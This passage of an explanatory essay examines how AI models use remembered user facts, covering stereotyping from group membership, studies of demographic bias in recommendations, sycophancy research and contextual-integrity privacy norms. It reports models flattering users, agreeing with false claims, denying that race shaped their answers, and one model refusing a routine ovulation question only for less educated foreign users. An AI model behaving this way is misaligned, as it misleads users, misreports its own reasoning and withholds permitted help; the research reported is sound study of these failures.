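Grouping works best when each memory clearly belongs to one part of the user's life. A memory can still leak into an unrelated answer if it is under the wrong heading or is close in meaning to the request. Headings also can't replace a judgment of relevance, because a fact from another domain is sometimes the one that matters most. Ruth's peanut allergy would appear under health, but her dinner request is about food. A model given the whole list can still find the allergy, but a system that used the headings to discard entire groups would miss it and suggest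 the satay again.

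## Facts that predict a preference and the problem of stereotyping

Some facts about a user, such as Ruth's age or religion, identify a group the user belongs to, and a system can use them to guess at tastes the user has never mentioned. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that did this to recommend novels. Grundy asked new users for a few words describing themselves. Those words, and other cues such as a first name, activated stereotypes, which were lists of characteristics that people of a certain kind tend to have. Each characteristic had a value, typically from −5 to 5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The stereotype of a sports person, for example, gave a taste for thrills a value of 5 and a confidence rating of 700.

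Rich intended better evidence to override these group defaults. A stereotype called ANY-PERSON gave every user middling values with very low ratings, so almost anything more specific replaced them. When active stereotypes disagreed, Grundy averaged their values, weighted by rating. For example, the feminist stereotype predicted a piety of −5 with a rating of 800. If another stereotype had predicted +1 with a rating of 400, the average would have been −3. Grundy also recorded which stereotypes had led to each inference about the user, so it could look for the source of a mistake.

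In Rich's sample session, a user named John Greene includes "jewish" among the words that describe him. Grundy infers that he is politically liberal and interested in God, and suggests a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. When he declines, Grundy asks about its reasons for the suggestion one at a time, starting with those it is least sure of, until he says that the relationship of man to God doesn't interest him. His answer then replaces the assumption Grundy had based on his group.

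Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They liked the sound of 72% of the 141 books it chose for them, compared with 47% of 114 books picked at random. Grundy chose which features of its own picks to describe but described the random books by random features, so some of the difference may come from better descriptions. The study also didn't compare Grundy with a system that simply asked people what they like to read.

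Grundy used stereotypes to infer that ten users were interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them were. The tenth fitted three of the stereotypes that predicted the interest but didn't have it. Rich also noticed that early inferences had more influence than later ones, because they determined which questions and books came next.

### Circumstances and odds

Ruth's age changes the right answer to her ibuprofen question, but it is only a clue to which films she would like. More 67-year-olds than 30-year-olds may enjoy films from the 1960s, but that doesn't make an old film the right recommendation for her.

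Age predicts both film taste and the drug dose a person needs, but only statistically. Some people of 67, for example, have healthier kidneys than some people of 40. A more useful way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether age would still matter if the assistant knew the user's tastes. Once Ruth has named her favorite films, her age adds little to a film recommendation, but it still matters to the dose. A kidney test could partly replace age in choosing the dose, but an assistant rarely has the result.

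The same fact can change the right answer to one question and only make a particular answer more likely for another. Ruth's religion could change the right answer if she asked which hymns suit a Lutheran funeral. If the assistant used her religion to guess whether she likes comedies about priests, it would only make one answer more likely. Stereotyping means treating a user as typical of a group without adequate evidence about that user. The guess about comedies could therefore be stereotyping, but the advice about hymns would not be.

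### How much a direct statement adds

Bayes' rule shows how quickly individual evidence can overtake a group fact. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | has the taste) / P(evidence | lacks it).

Suppose half of all users like very hot food, so the odds that a given user does are 1 to 1. In some group the share is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, so membership multiplies the odds by 1.5. Then the user says, "I love very hot food." If people who like it are 20 times as likely to say this as people who don't, the statement multiplies the odds by 20.

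The table applies this to the earlier choice between a hot and a mild curry, where the hot one is better only if the chance that the user likes hot food is more than two-thirds. The table assumes that each piece of evidence is equally informative inside and outside the group.

| Evidence about the user | Chance without group fact | Chance with group fact | Better curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | Mild either way |
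| Once ordered a hot dish (odds × 1.5) | 60% | 69% | Mild without, hot with |
| Says "I love very hot food" (odds × 20) | 95% | 97% | Hot either way |

After the direct statement, membership adds less than two percentage points and doesn't change the recipe. It also doesn't change the recipe when the assistant knows nothing else about the user. It matters only in the middle row, where the other evidence is weak and the decision is close, and there it raises the answer's expected value by just 0.15.

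A group fact matters more if the groups differ greatly or a mistake would be serious. In the satay example, a group fact that raised the chance of an allergy from 1% to 3% would change the recipe because 3% is above the 1.8% threshold, even though 97% of the group have no allergy.

Survey data show a similar pattern. *ExpertIVS* (2026) used language models to simulate how individuals in 12 countries answered the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. Given a description of each person's values, the simulations were 90.78% accurate with the person's demographic details and 90.54% accurate without them. This is an easy case for individual evidence, because the descriptions bore directly on the questions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested predictions of which of two AI answers a person would prefer. Demographic information lowered accuracy on new choices,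 and individual evidence didn't help much either. With a median of six conversations per person, the largest estimated gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people prefer in general added 1.11.

### Accurate on average, wrong about the person

Demographic facts alone can improve an assistant's guesses about a user even when they reveal little about the individual. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without the demographic profiles of 1,000 respondents, and compared the models' answers with each respondent's own. The profiles raised the average correlation for five of the seven models, including GPT-5.1 (from 0.584 to 0.613) and Llama-3.1-70B (from 0.336 to 0.605).

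The researchers also counted how often a model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the respondent's own answers were. For GPT-5.1 with profiles, this happened for 81% of respondents. When they replaced the model's answers with those of another person from the same group, the rate was about 50%.

The paper treats any rate well above 50% as stereotyping, but a good predictor that knows only someone's group would guess the typical answer for everyone in it, giving a rate of nearly 100%. GPT-5.1's rate of 81% therefore isn't evidence that it used the profiles badly, though it is a reason not to treat such guesses as knowledge of the person.

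Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered GPT-5.1's rate to 32%, so its answers were less typical, but they weren't more accurate. Its correlation with the respondents fell to 0.539 and 0.574 for the two kinds of conversation, which is worse than with no information at all. GPT-5 had written these conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they couldn't contain the respondents' real opinions. With 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved away from the typical answers, but the test didn't measure whether they moved toward the users' own views.

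### Recommendations that follow group cues

Experiments on recommendations have tested whether models react to a user's group when nobody has asked them to. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 synthetic requests to seven chatbot models, asking them to recommend universities, or neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, while others hinted at it through dialect or a mention of something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. For each answer, the researchers averaged the percentage of people of the user's race across the recommended places.

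Stating a race other than White raised this share strongly. Associations raised it less, but consistently, and dialect had a small effect that was only sometimes significant. The researchers then asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations. When GPT-4o's answer to Black users was no, the neighborhoods it had suggested were 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no sign of race. Every model showed a significant difference of this kind for users who weren't White, so a model's denial is poor evidence that a fact had no effect on its answer.

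A model's reasoning can also mention demographic details that its final answer leaves out. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examined coding requests that contained demographic cues. References to nationality appeared 21.6 percentage points less often in the models' answers than in the reasoning that preceded them.

Models can also infer a user's group from their interests. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through three small open-weight models. In some, the simulated user mentioned foods (such as miso soup), drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a group. The researchers used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read an attribute from the model's internal activity. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe identified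 the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

A probe might detect the topic rather than an assumption about the user, but some answers showed the assumption too. After such a conversation, when asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture, Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop. But when asked directly for the user's race, the models almost never named the stereotyped group.

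Even when users had stated their gender, the probe assigned them the wrong one in up to 38.6% of conversations with Llama if they then discussed interests associated with another gender. The researchers could largely correct this by adjusting the model's internal activity toward the stated group. When the user had stated no group, a similar adjustment toward "no information" failed, and answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

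The closest test of the Bayesian argument comes from Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B a person's film or music history and asked for recommendations. They then added one sentence stating the person's gender, age or both, and changed nothing else. Because models also react to trivial changes in wording, Gan and Dong compared the effect with that of three paraphrases that mentioned neither gender nor age.

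The added sentence changed the lists more than the paraphrases did. To find the direction of the change, the researchers calculated how much more popular each item was within the user's group than among all users. The lists moved toward the group's favorites for all three models on both datasets, even though the models already had direct evidence of each person's taste.

Gan and Dong then reordered the lists to favor items less typical of the group, especially for users whose history was unusual for that group. This reduced the shift toward group favorites by 62%. More lists contained something the user had in fact liked, though one measure of ranking quality fell slightly. So the group's favorites had displaced some items that suited the user better.

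### Worse answers for some users

A group fact does more harm when it worsens an answer that shouldn't depend on the user at all. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that three models of the time answered correctly with biographies that differed in country and education.

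| Biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| US, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iran, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| US, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iran, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

The biographies hardly affected GPT-4. Llama did worse with any biography, including that of an educated American, so irrelevant text explains much of its drop. Claude's score fell sharply only when the user was both Iranian and less educated. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. It refused to tell one of these users on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered correctly for everyone else. The researchers concede that the generated biographies were caricatures. Real users also seldom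 give a biography before asking a science question.

A memory feature can supply such a biography automatically. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) put user profiles in the system prompts of 15 models and asked them what the people in short scenarios would most likely feel. They had removed nine of the original 42 questions because reviewers thought the answers might reasonably depend on the user's background. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 91% correctly without a profile, 80% with the profile of a wealthy, well-connected user and 77% with that of a disadvantaged user. Accuracy changed significantly in 11 of the models and nearly always fell.

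Adding any profile hurt Claude's answers more than making that profile disadvantaged did. The gap between the two profiles also varied in direction across models, and Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged users. These results support leaving the profile out of such questions, which would remove both the harm and the gap.

### The argument against guessing tastes from groups

The argument's three premises aren't equally strong. One is that the errors fall on atypical members. Suppose an assistant serves hot curry to everyone in a group where 60% like it. It makes fewer mistakes than it would by choosing at random, but they all fall on the same 40%, who get an unsuitable dinner every time. The burden is smaller if the system learns from the first complaint, as Grundy did, and larger if users can't see what they missed, such as a university that never appeared on the list.

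Another premise is that users didn't ask for this tailoring. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" probably wants race to affect the answer, while someone who mentions volunteer work may not. A fact saved in memory is even weaker evidence that the user wants it considered, because ChatGPT saves most facts without being asked. But Ruth didn't ask the assistant to consider her age when she asked about ibuprofen, and it should. The lack of a request therefore counts against using a group fact mainly when the aim is to please the user, because the user is then the best judge of what would help.

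The third premise is that repeated use reinforces the pattern. An assistant that recommends only a group's favorite films will see the user watch some of them and may record this as evidence of taste. It gets no chance to learn whether the user would like films it never suggested. Rich's observation about early inferences describes the same mechanism. Yet Grundy's stereotypes also improved with use. Its stereotype of men initially predicted a strong taste for fast, suspenseful books, but became more moderate after male users responded to its suggestions. A system can therefore avoid this reinforcement if it offers some variety and learns from rejections. The experiments above measured single answers, so they don't show how strong the effect is over months of use.

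These premises support a rule close to the one in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), that users with similar histories should receive similar recommendations regardless of sensitive attributes such as gender. The study also found that telling a model to avoid bias could improve fairness by up to 74%, but sometimes made the model overcorrect for a gender it had inferred from pronouns.

### When ignoring a group fact does harm

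A rule against using any group facts would harm users too. Ruth would get the wrong advice about ibuprofen. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give needs an answer based on the law where they live. Someone who keeps kosher and asks for a week of dinners shouldn't get a shrimp recipe.

Ignoring a user's group also doesn't make an answer neutral, because the model's default answers already reflect some groups more than others. In Kantharuban and colleagues' experiment, White users received much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users got recommendations that reflected their race only if they revealed it.

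This reply is convincing for medicine, law and diet, where a user's group membership affects their circumstances and therefore the right answer. It does not justify guesses about taste. Choosing a neighborhood is a harder case, because some people want to live near others who share their background and some don't care. A user's race changes how likely they are to want this, but doesn't establish that they do. Moving house is a major decision, so it is worth asking the user one question about what they want to avoid a wrong guess.

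### Religion and nacho toppings

In one LUCid request, a user asks the assistant to recommend nacho toppings. Okite and colleagues consider the user's religion or culture necessary for a good answer, and the model must infer it from an earlier conversation about something else. They can argue that a religion may forbid bacon, so the choice of toppings is a matter of diet and not just taste. A critic can reply that the model has stereotyped the user twice, first by inferring a religion from a remark and then by assuming that the user follows its dietary rules.

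To distinguish the two positions, suppose a user once mentioned a family gathering for Eid, and the assistant puts the chance that the user is Muslim at 70%. Suppose also that 80% of its Muslim users avoid pork for religious reasons. The chance that this user does so is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. The assistant could offer a varied list of toppings that includes bacon, or a list that it introduces as halal because of the user's religion.

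| Answer | Value if user avoids pork | Value if user eats pork | Expected value at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied list with bacon as one option | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |
| List introduced as halal | 10 | 5 | 7.8 |

The varied list is better until the chance that the user avoids pork exceeds 83%. By these numbers, even a user who has said "I'm Muslim" should get the varied list, because the chance is then 80%. A user who has said "I don't eat pork" should get a list without pork. A stated diet is much better evidence about toppings than a stated religion, and both are better evidence than a remark about a party.

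The result changes if the assistant must order a single plate. Suppose bacon nachos are worth 10 to someone who eats pork and −20 to someone who avoids it, while bean nachos are worth 9 to both. Bacon is the better choice only if the chance that the user avoids pork is below about 3%. At 56%, the assistant should order the bean nachos, and it can do so without mentioning religion. Okite and colleagues are right that an inferred religion can matter to a food request, but the assistant doesn't need that inference to give the user a list to choose from.

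Inferred group membership needs more caution than stated membership because the AI can get the group wrong as well as the preference. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) used a name as a cue to a group only if at least 90% of the people with that name in North Carolina's voter records belonged to it. Even with that cutoff, up to one person in ten would be in the wrong group. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. The participants were more curious than distressed, but they were uncomfortable when an inference misrepresented them or when they didn't want the system to use it.

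Two other LUCid cases are easier to defend. In one, the user watched Martin Luther King's speech live, so they are almost certainly old, and age can affect the body in ways that change which sports are safe. In the other, the user asks for a reliable mobile carrier, and the answer depends on their country because a carrier that doesn't operate there is useless. If the assistant is only guessing the country, it can say which one it assumed so that the user can correct it.

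## How knowing a user's opinions makes answers sycophantic

An assistant that wrongly guesses a user's tastes may recommend an unsuitable film or dinner. Knowing the user's opinions can do more damage, because the assistant may say they are true because the user believes them. This is a form of sycophancy, as is unwarranted flattery. In the PersistBench tests, most remedies that reduced leakage barely reduced sycophancy.

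### Suitability, explanation and verdict

A fact about a user can affect which options suit them (*suitability*), how the answer explains things (*explanation*) and which claims it presents as true (the *verdict*). Ruth's peanut allergy affects which recipes suit her, and her nursing career affects how the answer explains a drug dose.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, argue that a system may adapt the phrasing and complexity of a factual answer to the person asking, but not its factual content. This can be written as a condition. If the correct answer to question q doesn't depend on user fact f, then

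v(q, F) = v(q, F without f),

where F is the set of facts the assistant holds and v is the verdict it gives. In other words, the verdict should be the same with and without the fact.

The assistant should judge the relevance of each fact separately. The dose of ibuprofen Ruth can take depends on her age, so her age may change the answer. But a nurse and a bus driver of the same age and health should get the same number, because profession doesn't affect the dose. Likewise, Ruth's politics shouldn't change what the assistant says about the effects of rent control.

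The same applies to a user's self-image. Suppose the assistant's memory also includes the fact that Ruth considers herself a loyal friend, and she asks whether she was wrong to skip a friend's birthday for a concert. The assistant can phrase criticism gently, but whether she was wrong depends on what she did and promised, not on her opinion of herself. Pulipaka and colleagues sort their sycophancy samples into three similar groups: deference to claimed expertise, agreement with beliefs and validation of identity.

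A changed verdict is harmful partly because the user may treat it as independent evidence. Suppose Ruth is 60% sure of something and thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time. If it agrees with her, Bayes' rule raises her odds of being right from 1.5:1 to 13.5:1, or about 93%. But if it would have agreed with any opinion she held, its agreement is not evidence and she should still be 60% sure. Users may not notice the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

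### Early experiments and the role of human feedback

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether a user's biography changes the opinions a model expresses. One of their three sets of questions, described in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023), combined political quiz questions with 58 user identities. A sycophantic model gives liberal answers when the user claims to be liberal. Wei, Huang and colleagues found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) that Google's PaLM model did this more when it was larger or had been trained to follow instructions. Because these questions had no correct answers, the researchers also tested models on false sums. Models that could recognize a sum as wrong still agreed with it if the user did.

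In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants of the time. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. To look for a cause, they analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers. Developers train assistants on such comparisons, so this may reward agreement.

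Agreement isn't always a fault, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reexamined whether people prefer agreeable answers, using three sets of human comparisons, including Anthropic's, and recorded whether each user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two sets were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

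The gap for invalid claims about morals or relationships was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Human feedback can therefore reward flattery, but how much depends on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

### Two weeks of real conversations

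These experiments mostly used short, artificial prompts. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, instead had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models new requests, with and without each student's history, and measured how much the models agreed with the student separately from how much they mirrored the student's viewpoint.

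The test of agreement used ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. In one, a traveler goes to a hotel during a 17-hour delay while a friend without a visa has to stay at the airport. Each request ends with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An LLM judge counted an answer as sycophantic only if it suggested no wrongdoing by the user. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 answers, with a kappa of 0.63.

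The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context, then the change in percentage points with each of three kinds of context. The synthetic conversations were about facts and writing tasks and contained nothing about the student. The memory profile was a model's summary of the student's conversations, up to 20 sentences long. A dash means the researchers reported no significant increase.

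| Model | No context | Synthetic conversations | Own conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | – | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | – | – | – |

A profile contains less information than the conversations it summarizes, so the large increases can't come from knowing more about the student. The instructions are a likelier cause. The researchers asked for personality traits when creating the profiles and told the model to use those traits when answering. Jain and colleagues suggest that instructions to personalize may matter more than the context itself, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that models were more sycophantic with memory systems than with plain chat history, and that extracting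 memories added substantially to the sycophancy.

Some of the Reddit verdicts are debatable once the details are removed. In one request, the user asks whether it is wrong to want quiet after work when a friend's guests stay until 7 PM, and many people would say no. This makes the rates measured without context unreliable, but it affects the increases less because every condition used the same ten conflicts.

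To measure mirroring, the researchers asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics. Students rated how closely the answers matched their own political views on a four-point scale. Giving the models a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model inferred the student's politics very accurately, its answers were about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it made no inference. Agreement in the personal conflicts didn't depend significantly on how well the model understood the student's personality.

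This kind of mirroring doesn't necessarily break the condition on verdicts. An assistant can describe voter identification to one user and paper ballots to another without saying anything false. But a user who hears only about policies they already favor gets a narrower view of the options.

### Whether unrelated text has the same effect

The synthetic conversations raised agreement by 5 to 15 points in three models. Better relevance selection couldn't have prevented this, because the conversations contained no user facts to leave out. The largest increase, in Llama 4 Scout, is the least certain because the model produced nonsense with 55% of the synthetic contexts and the researchers excluded those.

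Later experiments didn't find the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree inappropriately with a particular invented user. A long conversation about math, science and coding lowered such agreement by 1.45 points, and a profile of a different user changed it little. A profile of the user the message was written for raised it by 6.97 points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 in GPT-4o mini.

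These results suggest that information about the user is the main cause, although unrelated text may affect some models. But long conversations containing personal details raised inappropriate agreement by about two points even when the details belonged to someone else.

### Advisers and debate partners

An assistant can be warmer toward a user without accepting more of the user's claims. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) measure the two separately, as *affective alignment* (emotional support and tentative wording) and *epistemic alignment* (adopting the user's beliefs or abandoning a position under pressure).

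The study tested nine models on five datasets, covering personal advice, moral judgment, debate, conflicts between goals and immediate wishes, and exam questions in law and philosophy. It added invented user profiles describing traits such as age, job, education and personality. An LLM judge compared answers written with and without a profile. The table shows how often the judge chose the personalized answer as having more of each quality, so 50% means no effect.

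| Quality | Personal advice | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 66% | 64% |
| Tentative wording | 70% | 68% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 27% | 51% |

Personalized advice was warmer but challenged the user's view of the problem more often. In moral judgments, the user's profile made answers warmer but didn't change how much responsibility they assigned to the user. In debates, the personalized answer was the more open one 70% of the time. A passage about Washington, DC, about as long as a profile, had no such effect in the one model tested.

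Kelley and Riedl propose that a user profile strengthens whatever role the model is playing. A model acting as an adviser uses the user's traits to diagnose the problem differently, while one acting as a debate partner treats them as a reason to seek common ground. They suggest that models learn these patterns from text in which advisers and peers behave differently.

The experiments don't establish this, because the questions and measures differed between roles. In the advice tests, words such as "might" and "perhaps" counted as affective alignment. In the debates, the same words counted as openness to the user's position, and therefore as a loss of independence. This difference in labeling may explain part of the contrast between roles. A better test would put the same questions to a model in both roles and score the answers the same way.

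In ten-round debates, showing one model its opponent's profile didn't significantly change how often it abandoned its position. When the opponent also argued from personal experience, the model's odds of abandoning its position were about 2.4 times as high as with generic rebuttals. Some of these reversals may have been reasonable, since the instructions allowed the model to reconsider if the arguments were compelling.

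On the exam questions, models lost accuracy when the user insisted on a wrong answer, but adding a profile didn't systematically make this worse. The profiles contained no opinions about the questions, so for questions of fact, a stored opinion on the subject is probably a greater risk than a description of the user's personality.

### Advice that depends on values

Suppose Ruth asks whether she should retire this year. If she values time with her nephew more than a higher income, that is a good reason to recommend retiring, but it doesn't affect how long her savings will last. If she believes they will last 30 years, the assistant should check that belief and tell her if the correct figure is 18.

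What a user wants now can also conflict with a longer-term goal. Kelley and Riedl wrote 250 scenarios with this conflict. In one type, the user prefers extreme workouts to the gradual training that prevents injuries. As simulated users pushed back over ten turns, the model's answers increasingly favored the immediate wish. An assistant should respect a user's decision to change goals, but objecting to a training plan doesn't make the alternative safer, so the assistant's estimate of the risk should stay the same.

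### An expert whose opinion is evidence

Suppose Ruth says that two drugs are safe to take together, and the assistant had put the chance of that at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If Ruth is a nurse, and nurses are four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. If she is a pharmacist, and pharmacists are 20 times as likely to say it when it is true, the odds become 20 to 9, or 69%. The pharmacist's opinion should change the verdict from probably unsafe to probably safe, which seems to break the condition.

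Using a pharmacist's opinion that a user quotes doesn't make an answer sycophantic, because the opinion is evidence about the drugs and should carry the same weight whoever quotes it. Ruth's job as a nurse is not evidence unless she also makes a claim about the drugs, so her job alone shouldn't change what the assistant says about them.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how models weigh claims from different people. They took questions that four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, had answered correctly, and added a statement supporting a wrong answer. The models followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user. But they followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. The condition rules out giving the user's claims this extra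 weight.

The models yielded about as often when told that only an independent grader would see their answers. This is evidence that pleasing the reader is not their only reason for yielding.

Giving weight to expertise helps only if the expert is right. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that endorsements from people with more expertise improved models' answers when the endorsements were correct and caused confident errors when they were wrong. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the same wrong hint on medical exam questions misled three small models more as the claimed rank of its source rose from first-year student to physician. An assistant usually can't verify a user's claim of expertise, so when asked about a dangerous drug combination, it should check the evidence instead of relying on a job title saved in memory.

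### A user who asks for encouragement

Suppose Ruth has written a short story and asks for encouragement. The assistant can reasonably spend most of its answer on what works. If she asks whether the story is ready for a publisher, her wish for encouragement can affect the wording but should not determine whether the answer is yes or no. However, the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested often gave more positive feedback on a text when users said they had written it or liked it, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it.

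Training a model to be supportive can make it sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with LLM judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or empathy. For all 20 values in the main experiment, emphasizing the value made the model agree inappropriately more often, by about three points on average. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and 20 random ones did not consistently raise or lower inappropriate agreement. Some of the instructions equated the value with agreement. Those for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that validate the user's views.

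Kelley and Riedl warn that users may mistake warm, tentative language for agreement, even when a careful reading shows none. If the story isn't ready, the assistant should therefore say so plainly, however gentle the rest of the answer is.

### A contested political question

When experts disagree about the effects of rent control, the correct verdict is an accurate account of the disagreement, and Ruth and her landlord should get the same one. Checking each sentence for accuracy isn't enough, because an assistant could give Ruth only the studies that support her view without saying anything false. The condition therefore has to cover which evidence the assistant includes and how strong it says that evidence is.

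The answer to "Should my city cap rents?" also depends on what matters most. Someone who mainly wants current tenants to be able to stay may reach a different conclusion from someone who mainly wants homes for newcomers, even if they agree on every fact. The assistant can explain which policies fit which priorities, but it shouldn't present Ruth's priorities as settled or change its account of the evidence to fit them.

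### Whether values and beliefs can be separated

A critic can object that people's opinions don't divide neatly into values and beliefs. A user may favor rent caps because she cares about tenants and thinks caps help them. An assistant that adapts its answer to her concern for tenants may end up endorsing her belief that caps help them.

The condition partly addresses this, because the assistant doesn't have to sort Ruth's opinion into parts, only decide whether the correct answer depends on it. The correct answer to "Does rent control make housing cheaper?" doesn't. Developers can check whether the opinion changed the verdict by swapping the stored opinion for its opposite and comparing the results. But many requests combine questions whose answers depend on the user's opinion with questions whose answers don't, and the assistant then has to separate what is true from what would suit the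 user. Checking the condition also won't reveal an error that every user receives.

Shapira and colleagues found that models less easily swayed by users were also less willing to accept good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from users 21% of the time and from more credible sources 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy made models less responsive to both users and credible sources. In two small open-weight models, removing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

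Making models more resistant to users' opinions does not always improve their answers. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' changes of belief with Bayes' rule and found that sycophancy could reduce errors in models that otherwise updated too little, because it happened to push them toward the right probability.

These results show that the two behaviors are hard to separate with current methods, but separating them may still be possible. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports a method that adjusts a model as it answers and substantially improves factual accuracy without losing the benefits of personalization. Shapira and colleagues call for training that separates sycophancy from useful updating. Such training could target the condition that a model gives a claim the same weight whether it comes from the user or from an equally reliable third party.

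The condition gives less guidance where people disagree about whether the answer depends on the user at all. If Ruth asks whether she was wrong to miss church for a concert, some people would say the answer depends on her religious commitments, and others would say it doesn't. The assistant can tell her whether she broke a commitment she had made, but the condition can't settle whether that made missing church wrong.

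## Relevant facts that an assistant should still leave unused

Ruth's opinion on rents should stay out of an answer about rent control because it has no bearing on what is true. Other facts would improve an answer, but the user may not want the assistant to use them. Suppose Ruth is short of money after her divorce and asks the assistant to write a letter asking her landlord for two more weeks to pay the rent. The divorce is relevant because it would explain the delay and might win some sympathy, but she may not want the landlord to know that she now has only one income.

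The decision-theoretic rule can include this as a negative value. Suppose mentioning the divorce is worth 5 to Ruth if she doesn't mind the landlord knowing and −20 if she does. If there is a 30% chance that she minds, the expected value is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5, so the assistant should leave it out. But the calculation leaves out her former husband's interest in who hears about the divorce. It also doesn't explain why Ruth would mind her landlord knowing but not her lawyer.

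### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an explanation called *contextual integrity*. It holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting, whether or not the information is secret. The theory divides each flow of information into five parts, and changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

| Part | Letter to the landlord | Letter to her lawyer about a will |
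|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, for Ruth | The assistant, for Ruth |
| Recipient | Landlord | Lawyer |
| Subject | Ruth and her former husband | Ruth and her former husband |
| Type of information | The divorce | The divorce |
| Terms of transmission | No duty to keep it private | Professional confidentiality |

The fact is the same in both letters, but the recipient and the terms differ. The purpose matters too. If Ruth wanted her former husband's name taken off the lease, the landlord would need to know that he had moved out, but the letter still wouldn't have to explain why the marriage ended.

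The theory gives less guidance where norms are new or disputed. People broadly agree on what a lawyer may do with a client's secrets, but not on whether telling an AI assistant something is more like telling a friend or a secretary.

A web search can give Ruth's information to someone new, even if only she reads the answer. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, to word a search query.

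### Which facts models disclose

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such norms when they write to other people. They invented ten users with an average of 147 facts each, about areas such as health, money, housing and relationships. Each user had about 46 writing tasks with a specific recipient, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan. For each task, the model received all the user's facts and wrote the message.

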